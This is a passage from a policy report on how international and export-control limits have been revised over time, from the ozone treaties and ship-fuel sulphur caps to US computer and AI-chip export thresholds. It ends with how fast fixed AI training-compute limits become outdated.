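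The panels' first assessment showed that halving CFC use would not be enough. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so chlorine would have kept building up even if every country had made the cut. In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50% target with a complete phase-out by 2000. They also committed to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule" (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). At that review, held in Copenhagen in November, they moved the end date to 1996.

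The table shows how much a developed country could consume in each year, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 text | 1990 adjustment | 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original text, a country that consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 could have consumed about 485,000 tonnes over these seven years. The first revision, the 1990 adjustment, reduced this to 245,000, and the second reduced it to 50,000. The 1990 adjustment also dropped the small cut due in 1993, so it was briefly looser than the original text, but it took effect in March 1991, long before the original 50% target would have applied.

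An amendment adopted at the same London meeting took effect more slowly. It added other chemicals to the treaty, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride, and entered into force in August 1992. By the end of July 1993, only 65 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). When the Copenhagen adjustments took effect that September, developed countries that had not ratified the amendment had to give up CFCs by 1996 but had no limit on carbon tetrachloride. The United Arab Emirates did not join the amendment until 2005, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

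### The later adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds of adjustments. Several concern hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), early substitutes for CFCs that do less harm to ozone, and methyl bromide, which farmers applied to soil to kill pests.

| Adopted | Main changes | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, London | CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) to end by 2000 | March 1991 |
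| 1992, Copenhagen | CFCs to end by 1996 and halons by 1994 | September 1993 |
| 1995, Vienna | Lower cap on HCFCs; methyl bromide to end by 2010 | August 1996 for most changes |
| 1997, Montreal | Methyl bromide to end by 2005, or 2015 in developing countries | 1998 |
| 1999, Beijing | Developed countries' remaining CFC production for developing countries to end by 2010 | 2000 |
| 2007, Montreal | HCFCs to end by 2020, or 2030 in developing countries | May 2008 |
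| 2018, Quito | A few continuing uses of HCFCs allowed | June 2019 |

The 2007 adjustment corrected a side effect of another treaty. HCFC production had been growing in developing countries, and IISD (2008), which reports on environmental negotiations, links the growth to payments under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms when they make one of the HCFCs, which gave some a reason to make more of that HCFC. *Treaty aims to protect ozone* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) reports that the parties moved the phase-out of HCFCs in developed countries ten years earlier. The change bound all parties within eight months.

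The 2018 adjustment loosened the rules by allowing HCFCs for servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*). These exemptions were narrow enough to leave the phase-out intact. The parties had decided in 2007 to check later whether such exemptions were necessary, and the technology panel had found that some were.

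### The slower route: the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs have a value of zero on the treaty's scale of ozone damage, so no adjustment of the old limits could have controlled them. The scale had become outdated, at least for governments that wanted the treaty to protect the climate too.

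Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* records six years of talks before the parties agreed to work towards an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The amendment weights each HFC by its warming effect instead of its effect on ozone. Developed countries must cut their HFC use by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. A smaller group that includes India must freeze its use in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047.

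The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, after 20 ratifications, and binds only the states that join it. Madagascar became the 174th in August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026), leaving about two dozen of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties outside. One of them, Iran, told the other parties in November 2026 that American and Israeli attacks had delayed its ratification (Tehran Times, *MOP38*, 2026). For states that have joined, the parties can now tighten the HFC schedule by adjustment, so further cuts to these gases should not require another round of ratification.

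### What a lower number could not fix

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although production for ordinary uses had been illegal everywhere since 2010. The limit for those uses was already zero, so the parties could not lower it. According to the Ozone Secretariat (2018), at their meeting in Quito that November they ordered two of the panels to investigate the sources of the emissions and the quality of atmospheric monitoring. Battesti (2018) reported in the trade press that they also promised to share any data they had on illegal production and use.

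Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, where small factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back. Scientists had found the problem with air samples taken outside the treaty's reporting system. It had not appeared in the official figures, which governments compile from company reports.

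HFC-23 now presents a similar difficulty. Governments' reports of their emissions do not match estimates from the atmosphere, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The gas lasts for 228 years on average (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*), so even a modest leak adds up. The treaty's definition of production also leaves out chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. This exemption would be sensible if nothing leaked, but some does, and changing the treaty's percentages would not account for those leaks.

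### Sulphur in ship fuel

Burning high-sulphur fuel produces gases that damage lungs and cause acid rain. The IMO limits the sulphur in ship fuel through Annex VI of MARPOL, its convention on pollution from ships. Governments adopted the annex in 1997 with a sulphur cap of 4.5%. As a new annex, it needed ratification by at least 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage, and it entered into force only in May 2005. Even then the cap had little effect, because heavy ship fuel contained about 2.7% sulphur on average.

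MARPOL uses tacit acceptance for changes to an existing annex, on much the same terms as SOLAS, but the objection period can be as short as ten months. A change takes effect six months after that period ends, so the fastest possible change takes 16 months. Recent changes have come close to this. Governments adopted a ban on carrying high-sulphur fuel on 26 October 2018, and it took effect on 1 March 2020. They adopted new rules on fuel sampling in November 2020, and these entered into force on 1 April 2022, according to Singapore's port authority (MPA, 2021).

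In October 2008, governments used this procedure to lower the cap to 3.5% starting in 2012 and to 0.5% starting in 2020. The revised annex was in force by July 2010. The first cut still left the cap above the average, but the second required most of the world's ships to change fuel or clean their exhaust.

#### A review written into the rule

In 2008 it was uncertain whether refineries would make enough low-sulphur fuel by 2020, so the rule required an expert review of supply and demand by 2018. If the parties then decided that ships could not comply in time, they could postpone the 0.5% sulphur limit to 2025, but they could not use the review to change the figure. Opponents could not delay the limit by blocking agreement, because it would start in 2020 unless the parties decided to postpone it. In most arms-control treaties, by contrast, a failed review leaves the old number in place.

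The official study found that there would be enough fuel, but one commissioned by oil and shipping associations found that refineries would fall short. The parties accepted the official finding in October 2016 and confirmed the 2020 date in IMO's *Effective Date of Implementation of the Fuel Oil Standard in Regulation 14.1.3* (2016). They decided more than a year before the review was due, which gave refiners and shipowners over three years to prepare. A ship that could not find legal fuel was supposed to report it, and owners filed only 55 such reports in 2020.

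The ban on carrying high-sulphur fuel made the limit easier to enforce, because an inspector in port can test the fuel in a ship's tanks but cannot easily prove what the ship burned in mid-ocean. Lakshmi (2018) reported in *Carriage Ban Adopted to Implement Sulphur 2020 Limit* that ships with scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, could still carry high-sulphur fuel. This exception fits the rule's purpose for air pollution, but many scrubbers discharge the dirty water into the sea.

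Tacit acceptance applies only after a majority has voted for a change. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. After the United States threatened to penalise governments that supported the charge, the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

### Why did revision work?

Lawyers tend to credit the design of the treaties for these revisions, and design does affect how soon a revision becomes binding after it is adopted. The HCFC and HFC decisions can be roughly compared, because the two families of gas have similar uses and many of the same manufacturers. The HCFC adjustment bound every party less than eight months after adoption. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which needed ratification, took more than two years to bind anyone, and after ten years it still does not bind everyone. A faster legal route would have shortened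 only this stage. The seven years between the first HFC proposal and the amendment's adoption had little to do with ratification. Governments disagreed about whether an ozone treaty should deal with climate change, and several hot countries worried about the cost of new air conditioners.

The availability of substitutes seems to better explain which chemicals the parties were willing to restrict. Methyl bromide was subject to the same adjustment procedure as CFCs, but some farmers had no good replacement. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, yet American strawberry growers received exemptions for about another decade. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that the parties were still negotiating such exemptions in 2007. Nitrous oxide is a stronger example because its emissions now damage the ozone layer more than those of any other single gas, but much of it comes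 from fertilised soil, and the parties have never put it on the treaty's lists. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaigners at the November 2026 meeting asked the parties to act on it.

The law and the development of substitutes influenced each other, though. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no commercial replacement. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute in Washington, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest, because they knew when the old market would shrink. The order of events supports his argument. Governments set a modest target, companies developed alternatives, the panels reported on them, and the parties then brought the deadline forward. If governments had waited for proven substitutes before setting a target, they might have waited a long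 time.

The small number of CFC producers also helped at first. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply and had the laboratories to develop replacements. It had opposed controls for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs. DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes at higher prices, and a worldwide rule would stop foreign rivals from undercutting it. Its support probably made the 1990 phase-out easier to agree on. However, the sulphur cap applied to tens of thousands of ships and to fuel from hundreds of refineries, and parts of both industries had argued for more time. Revision therefore doesn't require a small number of producers or a supportive industry, although the illegal Chinese foam factories show how much harder enforcement becomes when producers are small and scattered.

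It also helped that governments expected the limits only to tighten. The parties had agreed that less CFC and less sulphur were better, so they could argue about dates and exemptions without reopening the aim. Once a company had built a factory for substitutes, it wanted the limits to stay. Investing in substitutes would have been risky if governments had expected to raise the CFC limit in some years and lower it in others.

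Trade rules and financial aid kept poorer countries in the treaty while the limits tightened. Since 1991, richer parties have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. In November 2026 the parties agreed to provide $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than for the previous three years, and it comes when many developing countries face their first cuts in HFCs.

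On this evidence, I would say — no single condition explains the record.

The availability of substitutes probably had the most influence on which limits the parties were willing to tighten, and the treaties' legal design determined how soon the new limits applied and to how many countries.

### What a security treaty lacks

Governments can accept the risk of being outvoted on refrigerants much more easily than on interceptor speeds. A refrigerator works about as well with a new gas, but a government that gives up a missile or a tank may find nothing that protects it equally well. Its rivals' behaviour also matters more, because a country that secretly builds weapons may win a war. Secretly making CFCs earns a country some money and does a little harm to everyone.

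Military thresholds do not always need to move in the same direction. Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had to loosen Russia's flank limits to keep them credible, and the payload limit on drone exports is too strict for some aircraft and too lenient for others. Each time states revise such a limit, they reopen the question of who gains from the change.

Compliance is also harder to check under arms-control treaties. CFC-11 mixes through the atmosphere, so scientists in Hawaii could detect production in China without anyone's permission, whereas plutonium in a sealed store gives off no comparable signal.

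Finally, a party has more to lose by leaving the ozone treaty. A party that dislikes an adjustment can withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but Article 4 then requires the remaining parties to stop trading controlled chemicals with it. The United States faced no such trade ban when it left the ABM Treaty.

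## Did revising the computer export limit keep it useful?

Western governments have restricted exports of fast computers since the Cold War, and these controls are the closest precedent for a limit on AI training compute. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States raised its limit 27-fold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and in 2006 it replaced the unit of measurement. These revisions saved officials from licensing ordinary office machines. But the new limits mostly followed what manufacturers expected to sell, and the government never properly worked out what foreign weapons laboratories could do with the faster computers.

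### Who set the limit

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to decide what to keep from communist countries. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members include Russia but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but the arrangement is not a treaty. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license.

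The members have revised these lists by consensus at a plenary meeting every December since 1996, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports.

In the United States, the President can change the computer limit by regulation. In the defence authorisation act for 1998, Congress required the President to report to it before raising the limit for countries of concern. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers already offered computers between the old and new levels, all the military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. Parts of a change then had to wait 180 days before taking effect, a period Congress later cut to 60. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office),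 which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the President's reasoning. Its reports are the best evidence on how officials chose the limits.

### The first measure: MTOPS

Until 2006, the limit used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials rated each processor by the most calculations it could do in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. They then added the processors together at a discount, because processors that work jointly lose some time coordinating. If they shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75%:

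rating = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + … + TPₙ)

Here TP is the rating of a single processor. A computer with eight processors of 4,000 MTOPS each therefore scored 4,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 25,000 MTOPS. The score is theoretical, so two machines with the same score could perform quite differently on a real problem. MTOPS also measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations, so a buyer with a slower computer could often finish the same calculation by running it for longer.

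### How the limit rose

In January 1996, the Clinton administration replaced a general limit of 1,500 MTOPS with different limits for four groups of countries. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, were essentially forbidden.

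The table shows the speed, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence. The 1996 figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The July 1999 and February 2000 figures come from Johnson's *Export Controls* (2000), a GAO statement to a Senate committee. The next two rows come from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, and the last from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

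| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in 72 months, doubling about every 15 months (log₂(190,000/7,000) ≈ 4.8 doublings). The limit for military buyers started lower and doubled about every 11 months. GAO describes a nearly thousandfold rise since 1993, which would mean a doubling about every ten months, but GAO is comparing an early limit for all countries with a later one for tier 3.

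Over these years, the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest computers doubled about every 14 months, so the civilian limit grew, on average, at roughly the same rate as the machines. But the limit did not change for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in five steps over the next two and a half.

The last of these steps put the United States out of line with its partners. The other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in 2002, and State Department officials warned GAO that acting alone could make it harder to reach consensus on other subjects. The partners adopted the American limit of 190,000 MTOPS at the December 2002 plenary, and the United States updated its own general list a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The partners had a commercial reason to agree, since American companies could sell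 faster computers without a licence than their competitors could.

Officials more easily forgot numbers that no exporter cared about. A separate rule exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS, and officials left that figure in place until 2006, when the bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" it. By then, no controlled computer was that slow. The tier 4 level stayed at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor. This did not harm the policy, because the aim was to keep nearly all computers from those countries.

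### Availability and risk

The 1996 increases rested mainly on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The researchers judged that buyers anywhere could already get American-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by 1997. GAO found that the researchers had no empirical evidence for these judgments. The departments had also asked them to assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, but the government had too little data for them to do so. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either because, a former official said, nobody had assigned it the task.

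GAO reviewed foreign suppliers itself and disagreed, finding that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies, which had to obey American export rules, dominated the overseas market. The U.S. government was therefore partly responsible for the availability it cited. If it let American companies sell faster machines, those machines became easier to find, and it could cite this when it next raised the limit.

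The revision cut the number of computer licences the government issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military, often without the intelligence they needed. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

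Later increases followed the same reasoning. Johnson told senators that the President had acknowledged in his 1999 report that computers in the newly decontrolled range had military uses, such as designing advanced aircraft and developing sensors to find submarines. The administration would have wanted to control these computers, but it believed they were too widely available. It also relied on manufacturers' forecasts of what they would soon mass-produce, not on actual sales.

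In August 2000, officials expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so they set the export limit slightly higher, at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the accompanying report to Congress covered only 22 military uses. The government already had a study listing 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of these needed more than 20,000, the previous civilian limit.

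#### The forecast of 2002

The weakest justification was for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had written to the administration asking for a change. The President's report then predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which would score close to 190,000, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

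Demand was also low. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India that year. Commerce could have formally studied foreign availability, but its officials told GAO that they lacked the resources and that industry had made its case informally.

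Defense Department figures showed that computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of its computing needs. That was a good reason to examine the risk of exporting them, though not proof of danger, since most military computing is routine. But the officials who wrote the report told GAO that they had chosen the level by looking at the market and at what they thought they could control. The limit was 19 times the level, 10,000 MTOPS, at which the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that computers would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

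Commerce rejected GAO's criticism. It said the administration had reviewed the controls thoroughly, with input from the Defense and State Departments, and had consulted the other Wassenaar members. The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps. But it said they did not affect the main conclusion that governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively, because a buyer could link many small computers together.

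### The trouble with linked machines

Clusters were a problem for any limit on individual computers, because they divide a calculation among ordinary computers connected by a network. By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the United States set in August 2000. GAO included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. It reported that government experts and industry representatives considered MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence.

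Critics also faulted the rating because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast data moved between the processor, its memory and other processors. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, company representatives and academics found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the error to grow.

The Department of Energy agreed that a panel of experts should reconsider the whole system. The Departments of Commerce and Defense accepted most of GAO's findings but said a panel was unnecessary because they were already studying the question. When GAO asked for documents showing this, neither department supplied any.

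GAO's reports of 2000 and 2002 are a little hard to reconcile. In the first, GAO called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters well above the limit. In the second, it objected that a higher limit would let countries of concern obtain computers they had struggled to build. Both points have some merit, because a cluster's peak speed is a poor measure of how easy it is to use. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that operating a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Clusters are also better suited to problems that split into nearly independent parts than to those in which the processors must constantly exchange results. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not offer capabilities comparable to those of a single high-performance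 computer, which weakened the State Department's argument. In 2002 the controls therefore still made a foreign laboratory spend some extra time and effort, but less than one would expect from the numbers.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than eight years after the 1997 meeting, having raised the limit five times in between. The President could change the limit by his own decision, but replacing the measure required agreement on what made a computer dangerous, and every alternative had drawbacks. Officials considered counting processors or including the speed of memory and connections, but these options were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would also require a change in the law.

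The new measure was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar members had adopted in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that MTOPS had made cheap mass-produced processors look too similar to vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. Few companies made such machines, and they were especially good at the simulations that weapons designers run, so they were both more sensitive and easier to control. APP gives them three times the weight:

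APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of addition and multiplication on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second. Scientists use this long number format for precise work. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT.

Suppose an ordinary processor runs at 3 billion cycles a second and does four operations in each cycle. Its rate R is 0.012 trillion operations a second, and it contributes 0.3 × 0.012 = 0.0036 WT. A computer could contain up to 208 such processors and stay under the limit. Vector processors with the same peak rate would each contribute 0.0108 WT, so the computer could contain only 69 of them.

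The rule adds processors' speeds together only if the manufacturer has joined the processors closely with special hardware, so it doesn't cover those that a buyer connects through an ordinary local network. A cluster of a thousand of these processors had a speed of 3.6 WT but was exempt as a system. Officials had stopped trying to control clusters and acknowledged that the 0.75 WT limit took account of Chinese clusters already on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

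#### A looser limit in new units

The change of measure also loosened the limit. Every computer that exporters could already ship without a licence stayed exempt, and some that had been above the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS fell below the new one of 0.75 WT. The bureau expected about 90% fewer licence applications, although this meant only six fewer over six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002. Under the new limit, exporters could have sent 28 of them to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions.

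GAO thought APP was an improvement in principle, since it had asked for a new measure. But it could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the other levels they considered, because they had not recorded their reasoning. The officials had relied on the Top500 list, which the University of Tennessee and the University of Mannheim maintained from self-reported figures. The President's report again did not assess all the military uses or their effect on national security.

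Commerce replied that experts everywhere trusted the Top500 list and that the government had compared some of its figures with Defense Department tests. Defense said that a complete list of military uses would be impractical because there were too many and computers changed too fast. It added that a computer lasts only three to six years, so many exported machines were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the Pentagon no longer wants could still be useful to a weapons programme elsewhere. Defense was probably right that nobody could list every use, but it could have studied a few important ones. Its officials told GAO that such an assessment would be more useful to Congress, but the report did not include one.

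#### Later increases

Wassenaar members continued to raise the limit. The first row of the table gives the original figure.

| Wassenaar plenary | Limit (WT) | In American rules |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | April 2006 |
| December 2009 | 1.5 | 2011 |
| December 2011 | 3.0 | 2012 |
| December 2013 | 8.0 | August 2014 |
| December 2015 | 12.5 | September 2016 |

Between the first and last of these plenaries, the limit doubled about every 30 months, half as fast as the civilian MTOPS limit had. It has since reached 70 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2014 increase by citing rapid progress in multicore processors, another argument based on the market.

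The duty to report to Congress sometimes slowed the change. In September 2010, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put many of the previous plenary's decisions into effect but postponed the computer limit because the President had not yet reported. He reported in February 2011, 14 months after the plenary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The other increases in the table reached American rules within about nine months. This compares well with the treaties that require ratification, some of whose revisions never took effect.

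By then, though, the limit no longer kept China from having very powerful computers. In November 2010, a Chinese machine called Tianhe-1A ranked first on the Top500 list. Its builders had used a Chinese network to connect more than 20,000 processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia. Each Nvidia processor could do about 0.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives an APP of about 0.15 WT, far below even the 2006 limit.

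### Controls on AI chips

The United States changed its approach in 2022. In September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of the chips themselves to China. It acted outside Wassenaar, where Russia could have blocked consensus.

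The new measure, which officials later named total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also treated linked chips as a single system by restricting supplies to Chinese supercomputers that could do 10¹⁷ 64-bit operations a second within a given volume.

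APP had suited weapons simulations reasonably well, but officials could not have reused it for AI, because developers mostly train AI models with short numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The bureau had left short-number calculations out of APP in 2006 because they only inflated a machine's score for scientific computing. Nvidia's B300, a much more powerful AI chip from 2025, does only about 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Its APP is about 0.4 WT, so a single B300 would have been under the 2006 limit.

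#### Chips designed to fit under the line

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule within about a month with the A800. This chip had the same processing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not cover it. The company later modified a faster chip in the same way and sold it as the H800.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department removed the data-exchange condition, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to trigger the strictest controls. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density threshold, a company could have sold small, advanced chips for buyers to combine, much as earlier buyers had combined small computers. The strictest controls also covered any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density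 of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Feature that mattered | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s between chips | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s between chips | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s between chips | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | Density of about 2.9 | Below the 2023 thresholds |
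| H200 | About 15,800 | Memory speed of 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the thresholds. Its TPP was 32 points below one, and its density was just below another. Nvidia had cut the chip's processing speed but given it very fast memory, which the thresholds did not measure. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is generating responses, so the H20 could compete at this task with chips that the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China.

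In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, but in July it promised to grant such licences. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times as high, in return for 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule put this into practice. The Commerce Department would review applications individually, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule finally took memory speed into account, although officials were now using it to decide which chips China could buy. The rule left the licensing threshold at 4,800 but changed how officials treated chips above it.

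In January 2025, the Biden administration also set quotas for most countries on the combined TPP of the chips they imported. This would have dealt with clusters directly, because the quotas covered the total computing power a country could assemble, not just the speed of each chip. The Trump administration withdrew the quotas in May, before companies had to comply.

### A workable rule or a retreating one?

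The case for the frequent revisions is mainly practical. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected one of 6,100 by that autumn. If the limit for military buyers had stayed at its 1996 level of 2,000, a single ordinary processor would have exceeded it. The Commerce Department argued in *High Performance Computers* that it could enforce controls on a few advanced machines from a few companies, but not on mass-market goods. It said the limit should be just above what buyers of concern could get elsewhere. By that standard, a limit that rises with the market is working as intended, and officials can focus on the few exports that might matter.

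Critics could still object that the limit was supposed to protect a military advantage. If the government raises it whenever the industry has faster computers to sell, the limit will always look current, however much computing power it lets through. GAO made a version of this argument in four reports over eight years. Congress never acted on GAO's suggestion to make administrations complete the required analysis before changing the limit, according to the online record for *Export Controls* (2002). The law specified what the President had to explain, but an inadequate explanation did not stop a change from taking effect.

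The two sides disagree most about whether foreign buyers could have got the computers elsewhere. If they could, keeping the limit low would have cost American companies sales without protecting anyone. GAO's surveys of 1998 and 2002 suggest that buyers mostly could not get complete high-end machines elsewhere, so the government raised the limit earlier than it had to. The administration had the better argument about clusters. Anyone could buy the parts, including the processors, so no limit on complete computers would have stopped a capable buyer from building a powerful cluster, as Tianhe-1A later showed.

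The revisions therefore kept the rule workable for exporters and officials, but they did much less to keep computing power from foreign weapons laboratories. The government set each limit by looking at the market, and for years it applied the limit to single machines even though the danger came from many machines working together. These choices mattered more than delay, since the government usually updated the limit on time.

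The chip controls partly corrected the second mistake, because they cover the component that every large AI cluster needs. They also kept the licensing threshold at a TPP of 4,800 while chips improved, so the gap between what China could freely buy and the best American chip grew every year. This made the threshold stricter over time, but it also increased the value of the forbidden sales and gave Nvidia more reason to lobby against the limit. In January 2026, the US government opened the way to sales of chips with up to about four times that TPP, without changing the threshold.

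## How quickly does a fixed AI compute limit go out of date?

A limit fixed in FLOP goes out of date in two ways. Developers increase the training compute of their largest models about fivefold each year, so a reporting trigger that covered a handful of models when governments set it soon covers dozens. Algorithms also become more efficient, which weakens a cap on compute. Most published estimates imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in seven months to two years. A review conference every five years would be far too slow to keep up.

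### Training runs keep growing

The usual growth figure comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced text-based systems of their time) has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for that factor. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* had already found growth by a factor of 4 to 5 each year from 2010 to 2024. By comparison, the supercomputers that the MTOPS export limit had to keep up with took about 14 months to double in speed.

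Suppose governments set a compute threshold equal to the compute used in the current largest training run. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would reach ten times the threshold after about 17 months.

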